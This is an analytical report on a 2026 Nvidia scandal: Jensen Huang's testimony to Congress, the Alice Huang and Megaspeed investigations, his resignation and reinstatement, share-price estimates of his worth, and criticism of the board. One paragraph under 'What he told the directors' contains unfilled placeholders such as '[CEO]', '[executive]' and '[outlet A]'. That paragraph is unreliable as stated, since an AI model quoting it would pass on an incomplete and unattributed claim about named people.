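Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, released the 253-page transcript on 4 December, with a list of the passages they considered most important. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that, by the chairmen's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or about once a page altogether. The count doesn't separate minor details, such as dates, from important ones, such as warnings, and the chairmen chose passages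 that supported their criticism. But some of the gaps are hard to understand. For instance, Huang said he could not recall whether he currently held a US security clearance. Lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutors can rarely build a case on an answer like this, because they would have to prove that the witness did remember.

The Senate hearing lasted about three hours and was officially about export control oversight. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know how he had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him.

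### Alice Huang and Nvidia's secrets

Jensen Huang told the House committees that he had both a business and an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, and that he regretted it. He said "it never crossed my mind" that she might be a Chinese agent or spy. He still did not believe it when he spoke to the Senate, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said he had never received a defensive briefing, in which counterintelligence officers warn someone that a foreign service may be targeting them.

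If that is right, the officials who suspected Alice Huang of trying to influence him never told him so. They may have kept quiet to protect their surveillance, but this left Jensen Huang and his board without a warning they could have acted on.

Huang denied ever giving her confidential or sensitive information, but this covers only what he chose to share. Lawmakers also asked whether she could have used his devices. He first said he did not believe she had ever had unmonitored access to them. When they pressed him, NPR reported, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. This does not show that she took anything, but he cannot be sure that she did not, and the directors would need specialists to examine the devices before they could rule it out.

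Jensen Huang said Alice Huang never lobbied him about export controls or asked him to reveal his conversations with President Trump. He said he had never asked her or her husband for help with Chinese officials, and that he knew little about her husband, who reportedly has significant ties to the Chinese government. These answers support the view that Nvidia's commercial interests were enough to explain Jensen Huang's position on China, though a capable agent might have avoided making such obvious requests.

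People who hold a security clearance must report close relationships with foreign nationals. Huang could not recall whether he had told the government about Alice Huang. On 4 December Chris Wright, the energy secretary, confirmed that his department had given Huang a clearance and revoked it when he resigned, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Wright did not say when Huang had received the clearance, so it is unclear whether Huang held it during the relationship.

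Wright also said there were "no plans" to restore the clearance. A clearance often ends when its holder leaves a job, so the revocation does not prove that officials considered Huang a risk. But he had returned to the job, and the administration had assured Nvidia's board that he was not a risk.

### What Huang knew about Megaspeed

In mid-November the Commerce and Justice departments published details of their Megaspeed investigation that help in assessing Huang's answers. They had noticed "suspicious activity" at the company in 2024, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, US officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local law enforcement, according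 to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (CNA, 2026). They also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, who left at the end of August.

The "no sell" list helps explain why Megaspeed's orders stopped in the summer of 2025. Senator Tom Cotton had linked the halt to a crackdown on smuggling in Malaysia and Singapore, but Nvidia had also decided to stop supplying the company.

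Jensen Huang testified that he learned of that decision only afterwards and did not know the reason. He had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but did not recall the details. He also said Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing to support the claims of smuggling. That is compatible with the decision to stop selling, because a company may drop a customer as a precaution once the government starts asking about it.

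Huang had so many direct reports that he could easily have missed a decision about such a small customer. It is stranger that he knew so little about this one, since he had been involved with Alice Huang, who ran it. Megaspeed began buying Nvidia's chips in 2024, the year of the Shanghai trip, so the relationship and the purchases probably overlapped. But if Nvidia's staff cut off Megaspeed without consulting him, he was not protecting it at that point, which could count in his favour.

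Whether this warning reached the directors bears on whether they met their duty of oversight. By May 2025 Nvidia knew that federal investigators were looking into Megaspeed. The nominating and governance committee, which then oversaw export controls, should have been told promptly. Either the directors knew of the official suspicions long before they expressed confidence in Huang, or Nvidia's system for informing them had failed.

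Huang told the House committees that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with Trump, so investigators may struggle to reconstruct what he knew. Deleting messages is usually legal, but a company must preserve relevant records once it expects an investigation. Investigators will therefore want to know whether Huang kept deleting messages after May 2025.

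### What he told the directors

[CEO] told the Senate that he had not disclosed his affair with [executive] to the board, according to [outlet A]. [Outlet B] had reported that he lied to the directors about it. His testimony does not settle whether he lied, because he could have kept quiet about the relationship for years without ever denying it. But his silence alone prevented the directors from taking decisions about [company] out of his hands.

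The House committees also asked Huang about any other affairs since 2023. Mast and Moolenaar's summary of his answer contains a double negative, which leaves unclear whether he denied having had any. The answer could matter to the board, whose own investigation now covers his relationships with more than one Nvidia employee.

Huang also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered by phone to make administration officials available to the board, and that he had relayed the offer himself. According to NPR, he told the directors that the officials could give them "reassurance" that his return "would not represent a national security risk" and that he "had not engaged in any unlawful conduct". Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, Mollman and Feldman reported.

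Huang, who wanted to be reinstated, therefore helped to arrange the testimony in his favour. This need not have misled the directors, who could question the officials themselves. The second assurance, that Huang had done nothing unlawful, is a bigger problem. Earlier reports had described a narrower one, that he was not facing criminal charges. Officials could not yet know that he had done nothing unlawful, because the Justice Department was still leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Nine days after the reinstatement, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported, citing sources, that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia as well.

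Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked Huang what he could do to ensure that no president would again think the AI industry depended on him. Huang defended his decision not to name a successor, saying, "I bring something special to the company." He repeated the argument from Nvidia's proxy statement that a pool of candidates was better than a named successor, although the directors had to search for a successor without notice after that statement was published.

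### From denying smuggling to admitting it

Huang told the Senate that, "regretfully", he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In May 2025 he had told journalists in Taiwan that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, Bloomberg reported. Butts reported in *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* that he played down fears that the chips would help China's military in a separate interview with CNN. According to Mast and Moolenaar, in the House interview he at first refused to repeat his earlier denials, and admitted that there was evidence of smuggling only after repeated questions.

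Warren told the hearing that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people, lied to his investors", and perhaps to regulators. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) also reported blunt accusations of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China. Huang told the senators, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

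Huang's denial in May 2025 was too strong even then. Two months earlier, Singapore's law minister had publicly described a suspected fraud involving AI servers, although investigators did not yet know where the servers had ended up. In May, the month of the denial, US officials asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. Huang says he knew very little about the company. If that is true, he may not have been lying, but he denied a problem publicly without finding out what his own staff knew about it.

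Huang told the House that Nvidia's chips pass through many other companies before they reach a user, which leaves "too many points of leakages". He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, required its customers to do the same, and was working to strengthen its safeguards. Most of this is plausible, but it is less convincing as an explanation for Megaspeed, an official Nvidia partner whose executives the company knew.

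After the interview Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the risks to national security. The phrase also has a legal meaning, since US export rules treat sellers as knowing that a chip is going to a forbidden buyer if they deliberately avoid finding out. Mast was criticising Huang's attitude and did not claim that he had broken those rules. Prosecutors would use the same idea if they found that Nvidia had ignored obvious signs that its chips were going to forbidden buyers, but they would have to show more than ordinary carelessness.

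Moolenaar said that Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit". He and Mast called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year. Republican senator Katie Britt suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and her colleague Pete Ricketts questioned his credibility. Huang said he had fallen short of the standards Nvidia expected of everyone and took "full responsibility". But he did not give up his views on trade. He had told the House committees that selling China Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than those the government had approved for sale there, would be good for America.

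### Nvidia's ties to the White House and the Trump family

Huang was largely evasive in the House interview, but his answers showed how close he was to the White House, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026). He said he had spoken to Trump after the committees asked him to appear, but that they had not discussed his testimony.

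Nvidia had also given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. A month later, the administration decided to let the company sell its H200 chips to China. Meeks pressed Huang about the timing, and Huang said the two were unrelated. The gift and the decision are documented, but any link between them is inferred from the dates. Nvidia had long argued for such sales, so the government might have agreed without the gift.

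The New York Times reported on 30 November that Trump's Nvidia stock was only a small part of his fortune. His sons were officers of firms that had invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). The newspaper concluded that the family stood to profit if Nvidia did well after Huang's return. Stanciuc put the number of ties it had found at a dozen, but these included indirect ones, and the count gives little indication of how much money was involved.

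Two companies came up repeatedly: 1789 Capital, an investment firm connected with Donald Trump Jr., and Hut 8, a data-centre company connected with Eric Trump. BigGo Finance's *Trump Family Has 10-Plus Financial Links to Nvidia* (2026) calls Eric Trump Hut 8's chief strategy officer, but Tangermann (2026), in *Trump’s Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal*, describes him as a co-investor in one of its subsidiaries.

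Tangermann also cites a Guardian estimate that Trump gained as much as $15 million when Nvidia's shares rose after the reinstatement. The upper limit is uncertain because US officials disclose their investments only in broad ranges. If the estimate used the top of Trump's range, $58 million, he would have gained only about $3 million at the bottom of that range. He may also have bought or sold shares since the disclosure.

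None of this proves that Trump pressed for Huang's return to make money. He had obvious political reasons to want Nvidia's shares to recover, and the federal criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to a president. The White House denied any conflict, according to *Vækker stor kritik* (Madsen, 2026). Nvidia told the New York Times that it was helping to "accelerate the build-out of next-generation AI infrastructure globally", which did not answer the question about the family. Michael McCaul, a Republican and former chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected for a different reason, saying Trump's effort to reinstate Huang was itself a risk to national security.

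### Nvidia's notice of 4 December

The day after the Senate hearing, Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time because it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls. These are flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed, though they do not mean that there is one. Investors can no longer rely on the earlier audit in which the accounting firm PwC approved those controls, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*.

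Nvidia wrote that its senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. It named nobody in that passage, but elsewhere in the notice it identified Huang and Ajay Puri, its former head of worldwide field operations, as executives whose relationships were under investigation. On 23 November, the board had avoided saying whether Huang had broken company rules. Eleven days later, in the notice, which was signed by Colette Kress, who works for Huang, Nvidia came close to saying that he had.

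The second weakness concerned how Nvidia handled complaints. Staff had received earlier reports about a "former executive officer", apparently Puri, but the outcomes had not reached the right people. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* that Nvidia's policy did not specify when to escalate complaints, even those about its most senior executives. This is awkward for the directors, who are responsible for making sure serious warnings reach them.

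The notice also showed how far the board's investigation had expanded since 8 November, when the directors had described it as a response to a foreign intelligence effort. The outside lawyers are now examining:

- whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke US law, the code of conduct or the conflict of interest policy;
- whether his relationships with Nvidia employees broke company policy;
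- Puri's relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips;
- possible breaches of export controls.

Nvidia is separately reviewing certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, and checking its disclosures to investors against what Huang and Teter told Congress. Kress said at a conference on 1 December that she still expected the quarterly report to be on time, but Nvidia now plans to use the five-day extension the rules allow, which runs until 9 December.

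### The inquiries still open

| Inquiry | Subject | Powers | Next step or expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investigating committee | Executives' relationships and possible export violations | Can question employees and search company records, but cannot compel outsiders | No date announced |
| House Foreign Affairs and China committees | Espionage risk and diverted chips | Subpoenas; can refer suspected false testimony to prosecutors | No date announced; this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 |
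| House Intelligence Committee | The classified evidence | Subpoenas and access to intelligence | Plans to question Huang separately |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee | Nvidia's compliance with the law and Megaspeed | Subpoenas | Requested briefings in November |
| Senate Banking Committee | Export controls and how the government enforced them | Subpoenas | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to testify on 17 December |
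| Justice Department | Possible crimes by Megaspeed | Subpoenas, search warrants and criminal charges | No date announced |
| Commerce Department | Possible export violations | Fines and trade restrictions | The Justice Department has taken the lead |
| Singapore's authorities | Suspected false declarations about server purchases | Arrests and criminal charges | No date announced |

Singapore's government has stressed that its investigation of Alice Huang does not concern espionage. Whether or not it finds that she broke the law, the outcome may therefore not settle the American suspicion that she was a spy.

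The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel intervened (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that the general counsel had contacted investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book".

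The transfer itself does not look like a favour to Nvidia, because companies rarely benefit when a case moves to criminal prosecutors. A long delay before the transfer would be more suspicious, because it would have given people time to move chips or lose records. Lutnick can expect questions about this on 17 December, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily. He also reportedly helped persuade Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, even though his department had investigated one of the company's customers.

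The Justice Department could do Nvidia the most harm, but it answers to President Trump, who has taken Huang's side. During the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important. Trump had said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a matter involving Huang, but the FBI has not confirmed this. No charges against Huang, Nvidia or Megaspeed were public at the start of December.

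Congress can make people testify about the board's decisions, though it cannot prosecute anyone. Ricketts and other senators want to subpoena Nvidia's directors, who could explain what Huang told them and what the government's assurances were based on. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, demanded that Nvidia preserve all records even tangentially related. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new House chairs will have to issue their own. In the Senate, Warren is in line to succeed Scott.

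## What share prices say about Huang's value to Nvidia

Nvidia's shares fell as Jensen Huang's position weakened and rose by almost a third on the day he returned. These movements are the best evidence of how much investors thought he was worth to Nvidia, but other news also affected the share price in those weeks. Nvidia had about 24.1 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changed its market value by about $24 billion.

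| Date | Latest news | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Record close | About $239 | $5.8 trillion |
| 6 November, close | Last trading day before the board's first statement | $186.64 | $4.50 trillion |
| 9 November, close | The board has announced an investigation | $178.67 | $4.31 trillion |
| 11 November, close | The board is about to meet | $173.73 | $4.19 trillion |
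| 11 November, after hours | Nvidia is reportedly preparing to fire Huang | Below $160 | Below $3.9 trillion |
| 12 November, open | Huang has resigned | $151.00 | $3.64 trillion |
| 12 November, close | The same | $166.19 | $4.01 trillion |
| 13 November, close | The search for a successor has begun | $162.85 | $3.92 trillion |
| 17 November, 11:04 am | Huang has offered to return; results are due that afternoon | $154.38 | $3.72 trillion |
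| 19 November, close | Two days after the results | $145.98 | $3.52 trillion |
| 20 November, close | The SEC is reportedly examining Nvidia's accounting | $125.53 | $3.03 trillion |
| 23 November, close | The board has reinstated Huang | $164.50 | $3.96 trillion |

Nvidia's shares began falling before the scandal. By 20 November they had fallen for seven weeks in a row, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), so the first of those weeks ended almost three weeks before the New York Times' report of 29 October. Nvidia had already lost about $1.3 trillion by the close on 6 November. The early reports about Alice Huang may explain part of that loss, and so may the midterm elections. AI shares dropped on 5 November because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres, according to *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in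 a week* (Rahman, 2026).

Nvidia lost $573 billion in market value in the week of the resignation and $901 billion the following week, according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). Each was, at the time, the largest weekly loss by any company.

### Calculating an abnormal return

Nvidia's shares fell more than 8% after hours on 11 November, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to fire Huang. That is about $320 billion for a $4 trillion company, but few people trade after hours, so prices can swing widely. The next morning the shares opened 13% below the previous close, then recovered most of the loss to end the day down 4.34%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Nvidia regained about $370 billion between the opening and the close, although investors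 had known about the resignation all day, so their first estimates of what it would cost were evidently very rough.

To work out the abnormal return on 12 November, start with Nvidia's fall and subtract the market's. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 0.35% that day:

−4.34% − (−0.35%) = −3.99%

This slightly understates the effect, because the index includes Nvidia. It made up 6% or 7% of the S&P 500, according to Inquisitr. At a weight of 6.5%, Nvidia's fall took 0.28 percentage points off the index (0.065 × 4.34), which was most of the 0.35% decline. The other companies together fell about 0.07%. Relative to those companies, Nvidia's abnormal return was −4.27%, or a loss of about $180 billion.

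The same method also gives a loss for 9 November, the first trading day after the board announced its investigation. Nvidia fell 4.3%, closing at $178.67 (Moadel, 2026, *NVIDIA Falls 4% as Board Probe of Jensen Huang Weighs on Shares*), while the S&P 500 rose about 2.1% (Duprey, 2026, *Stock Market Today*). After correcting for Nvidia's weight in the index, the abnormal return was −6.8%, a loss of about $310 billion. Investors therefore marked Nvidia down more for that weekend's news than for the resignation.

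A full study would also adjust for how strongly Nvidia's shares usually move with the market. This adjustment would make little difference for 12 November, when the rest of the market barely moved. It would matter more for 9 November, when cheaper oil lifted shares generally and Nvidia's might have been expected to rise too.

### What the falls can and cannot measure

At most, a share price can measure how much better or worse investors expected Nvidia to do under Huang than under his successor. They did not know who the successor would be, so they were partly guessing. They were also reacting to other risks. The weekend reports made tighter export controls more likely, and shareholders had sued Nvidia and Huang by 10 November. Moadel reported that Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, said the main question was whether Nvidia had misled shareholders. These risks would remain if Huang stayed,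 and some might have grown.

*Internal probe into CEO Jensen Huang and 'foreign intelligence'* (Chapman, 2026) reports that on 9 November the analyst Dan Ives, of Yorkville Ives & Co., saw only a small chance of Huang leaving. If most investors agreed, most of that day's loss must have come from something other than the prospect of losing Huang.

The SEC's inquiry was a separate cause of the later falls. The Wall Street Journal revealed it on 17 November, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the agency's enforcement staff were examining possible accounting problems. The shares fell 14% that day, which cost shareholders about $490 billion. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) linked the concern to a change in Nvidia's sales figures by country. Nvidia had begun to assign sales to the country of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing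 address, and Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, disappeared from the list. The inquiry was at an early stage and may not lead to any charges.

In February 2002, with Huang firmly in charge, Nvidia disclosed an SEC inquiry into its accounts, and its shares fell 8% the next day, according to Phillips. The SEC closed the case 19 months later without a fine. One old case is weak evidence, but it suggests that accounting fears could have caused much of the fall on 20 November even if Huang had stayed.

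Share prices also respond only to the part of the news that investors did not already expect. On the night of 11 November, bettors on Polymarket put the chance that Huang would resign or be removed by the end of the year at 88%, Reuters reported. If losing him would cost shareholders $500 billion and they agreed with the bettors, the share price would already reflect 88% of that loss, or $440 billion. Confirmation of his departure would then take off only another $60 billion, and that last movement alone would greatly understate his value.

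By the same reasoning, the abnormal loss of $180 billion on 12 November can give an estimate of Huang's full value. The estimate depends on how likely investors thought his departure was at the previous day's close.

| Chance of departure already in the price | Share of the loss still to come | Implied value of Huang |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $200 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $360 billion |
| 88% | 12% | $1.5 trillion |

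The figure in the last row is too high, because the odds jumped to 88% only after the Wall Street Journal published its story, when the market had closed. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, had put Huang's chances of staying at 50-50 by 10 November, according to Moadel. If investors still gave Huang those odds the next afternoon, he was worth about $360 billion, or between 8% and 9% of the company's value. This estimate assumes that his departure caused the whole abnormal loss. It also assumes that bettors and professors are a fair guide to what shareholders believed, which they may not be.

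### Whether the reinstatement gives a cleaner estimate

In some ways 23 November is a better test of Huang's value. The board had publicly ruled out his return six days earlier and changed its mind over a weekend, when the market was closed, so most investors had little time to adjust. The shares rose 31.05%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026), and Nvidia's market value rose by about $940 billion.

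Correcting for the index matters much more here, because the S&P 500 rose 4.30% that day. Nvidia's weight in the index had dropped to about 5% by then, but its rise still accounted for about 1.6 percentage points of the gain. The other companies rose about 2.9%, which leaves Nvidia with an abnormal return of about 28%, or $850 billion. This may be an underestimate, because Huang's reinstatement probably lifted many of the other companies' shares too.

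But investors received other good news with the reinstatement. President Trump publicly repeated the government's assurances about national security and Huang's conduct, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026). His statement made severe penalties for Nvidia look less likely and showed that he supported the company. Some investors may also have decided that the shares had fallen too far the previous Friday.

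Shareholders may also have partly expected Huang's return. If on 20 November they still gave him the 40% chance that bettors had given him three days earlier, the rise reflected only the remaining 60%, and his full value would be about $1.4 trillion. That is nearly half of Nvidia's value that Friday and about four times the estimate from his resignation. His value can hardly have quadrupled in eleven days, so the government's assurances and relief at the end of the crisis probably explain much of the rise.

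A much shorter period on 17 November avoids some of these problems. *Jensen Huang Breaks His Silence* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares stood at $150.58 just before Huang announced that he would be honoured to return, and had reached $154.38 by 11:04 am. That 2.5% rise was worth about $92 billion. If the announcement made his return 25 percentage points more likely, the rise implies he was worth about $370 billion, close to the estimate from 12 November. If it made his return only 10 points more likely, the figure is $920 billion. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, since the directors had given no sign that they would accept his offer.

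The share price moves on all three days fit reasonably well with Huang being worth several hundred billion dollars to Nvidia, which makes the board's caution on 11 November understandable. In older research, by contrast, share prices usually rose after a founder's sudden death.

Huang's return did not undo all the damage to Nvidia's share price. Between the close on 6 November and the close on 23 November, Nvidia's shares fell 12% while the S&P 500 fell about 2%. Huang was chief executive on both dates, so his absence cannot explain the difference between the two closing prices. The gap of ten percentage points is worth about $450 billion, a rough estimate of what the scandal, the SEC's inquiry and the doubts about Nvidia's governance cost shareholders even with Huang back in charge. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) reports that the shares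 fell again on 24 November as the surge in AI companies "quickly fizzled".

### Analysts' estimates

The research firm Bernstein cut its price target for Nvidia from $400 to $200 on 12 November. A price target is an analyst's forecast of a share's price, usually about a year ahead. Bernstein's analyst, Stacy Rasgon, called Huang "the visionary" behind Nvidia's position, which implies that investors had less reason to believe in the company's future chips without him.

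Across all of Nvidia's shares, Bernstein's cut to its price target came to $4.8 trillion, more than the whole company was worth. Losing Huang can hardly explain all of it. The share price had already fallen by more than a quarter since October, so Bernstein was probably also adjusting for that fall. The new target was still 20% above that day's close, so Bernstein expected the shares to rise even without Huang.

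Other analysts had expected a smaller loss, of about 20%. The shares fell 12.75% in the week of his resignation while the S&P 500 gained 2.5%, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). That is an abnormal return of about −16%, close to the analysts' estimate, although the week's losses had several causes. CNBC's Investing Club, a service for private investors, had lowered its rating to the equivalent of "hold" on 10 November but kept its shares. Richard Reyle of Questar Capital Partners told CNBC that Huang's removal would make Nvidia "uninvestable".

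The people Reuters interviewed on the night of the meeting broadly agreed that demand for Nvidia's chips would hold up in the near term. They disagreed mostly about how much of Nvidia's value lay in products that did not exist yet.

### The results of 17 November

Six days after Huang left, NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, above its forecast of $108 billion. Revenue was up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it, and net income was $65.3 billion. Colette Kress said that "our roadmap is on track".

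These figures don't measure how Nvidia performed without Huang, because he was still in charge when the quarter ended on 25 October. They are less certain because Nvidia later found weaknesses in its financial controls.

The outlook is more relevant, since Kress presented it and most of the next quarter still lay ahead. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. That is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but the new quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue per week would grow only about 4%. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. These forecasts don't necessarily signal trouble, because Nvidia had just beaten its last forecast by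 7%.

Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It had also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Its managers evidently did not expect Huang's departure to make customers cancel orders. But Huang had overseen the chips those customers were buying, and six days was too short to judge how well a successor would choose the next ones.

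The shares fell 2.9% the next day despite the strong figures (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days*). But Harvey Jones had also ruled out Huang's return on the earnings call, and investors had just learned of the SEC's inquiry, so the fall does not show that they were disappointed with the results.

### Other AI companies

Rival chipmakers gained from Huang's troubles. AMD rose 4% and Broadcom 3% after hours on 11 November, and they closed up 5.9% and 5.5% the next day. Investors apparently expected them to win some of Nvidia's customers. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that if AMD's or Google's chips became better than Nvidia's, "people will switch over and buy them". If he was right, part of what Nvidia's shareholders lost went to its competitors' shareholders, and the AI industry as a whole lost less than Nvidia did.

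Shares in two companies that depended on Nvidia fell after hours on 11 November. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from Nvidia's chips, fell 6%, and Micron, which makes memory chips, fell nearly 2%. Some investors told Reuters they worried that a new chief executive might be less willing to support the customers Nvidia finances, or that a weaker Nvidia might be less able to. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers alone by late August, according to Moadel.

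CoreWeave's shares rebounded and were up 11% by the following afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Rises 8.8% Despite Jensen Huang Resignation and Board Probe* (2026). CoreWeave had filed its quarterly report that morning, so the rise may have had nothing to do with Nvidia.

On 23 November CoreWeave's shares rose 22%. Dell, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips, and the data-centre company IREN also rose more than 20%. Such large gains suggest that investors had seen Nvidia's crisis as a threat to companies with ties to it, although the government's support for Nvidia may have reassured them as much as Huang's return did.

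## The dispute over how the board handled it

Governance experts criticised Nvidia's directors before Jensen Huang resigned. Early on 11 November Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Lin it was unclear whether a "captive board" was willing to question or punish him. In most corporate scandals, she said, the board replaces the chief executive or puts him on leave while it investigates. A few hours later Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale argued in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang* (Tian 2026) that shareholders might have grounds to sue the directors for overlooking warnings about Megaspeed.

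Pozner's doubts looked misplaced that night, when the directors accepted Huang's resignation. Sonnenfeld then sided with the board against Huang's supporters. George (2026), *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros*, which Sonnenfeld co-wrote, argued on 15 November that the directors had recognised a national security problem they had neglected. It also ruled out a return for Huang like Steve Jobs's or Sam Altman's. Two days later, in Henriques (2026), *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, Sonnenfeld and two colleagues again complained of a "real collapse of board oversight".

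The reinstatement on 23 November divided the experts more sharply. In *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, Bomey (2026) quoted Charles Elson, a governance specialist formerly at the University of Delaware, who saw "a total lack of backbone". Umesh Ramakrishnan, of the executive search firm Kingsley Gate, told Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, that the directors had publicly shown their incompetence by reversing their biggest decision within six days. Kahn also quoted Jeff Christian, who runs a rival search firm and replied that "the board had to act" because Huang's absence was hurting Nvidia more than his return would.

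Most of the academics quoted in the press sided with the critics. Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, was an exception and wrote the fullest defence of the board. In *Harvard Law professor* (2026), he called the rehiring one of the best governance decisions ever, measured by the value it created for shareholders. But Nvidia's shares had fallen after the directors let Huang go, so much of the gain on 23 November only reversed a loss that the directors had helped to cause.

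### Whether to wait for the investigators

The board reinstated Huang while its own lawyers were still investigating him, and Tian counted this among its worst mistakes. Linda Ford, who heads the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, was less critical. She told Kahn that boards can change their minds but that shareholders would want to know what had changed.

Fried argues that the directors took Huang back because they had learned something new. In his account, they had let him go mainly because they feared that Washington would pursue Nvidia, its executives and perhaps the directors themselves for damaging national security, and President Trump's assurance removed that fear. Fried thinks the affairs and the concealment can't have been the real reason for Huang's departure, because destroying $1 trillion of shareholder value over them would make little sense.

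Fried's theory explains the speed of the reversal, but it fits the events of 11 November less well. Huang resigned on the day the New York Times reported his relationship with a direct report, which had no obvious connection with national security. The theory also conflicts with what Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told employees about Huang's conduct and candour. If Fried is right, Jones told them only the lesser reason.

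However, on 13 November Bloomberg reported on documents from a company Alice Huang had founded. According to George, the company had told the credit registry of China's central bank that it held servers with banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. Some had first been sold to an official Nvidia cloud partner in Singapore. The documents don't show that Jensen Huang knew about any of this, but they gave the directors a good reason to hear from their investigators before voting.

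Waiting would have been expensive, since Nvidia had lost almost $1.5 trillion in market value in two weeks. The board therefore had a reason to ask the lawyers for a quick interim report on the most important question, whether Huang had lied to the board. The directors have not said whether they asked for one.

### How independent the directors were

Pozner called the board captive because some directors had become billionaires through Nvidia and some had worked with Huang since its founding, which she thought made it "impossible for them to act as outsiders". Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School in England, would limit directors to eight years, according to *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). By that standard, five of Nvidia's ten independent directors had stayed too long: Tench Coxe, Jones,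 Brooke Seawell, Mark Stevens and Dawn Hudson.

Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, had served on the board for only seven years, but he is also chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm, and has advised Nvidia on governance. Nvidia still counts him as independent.

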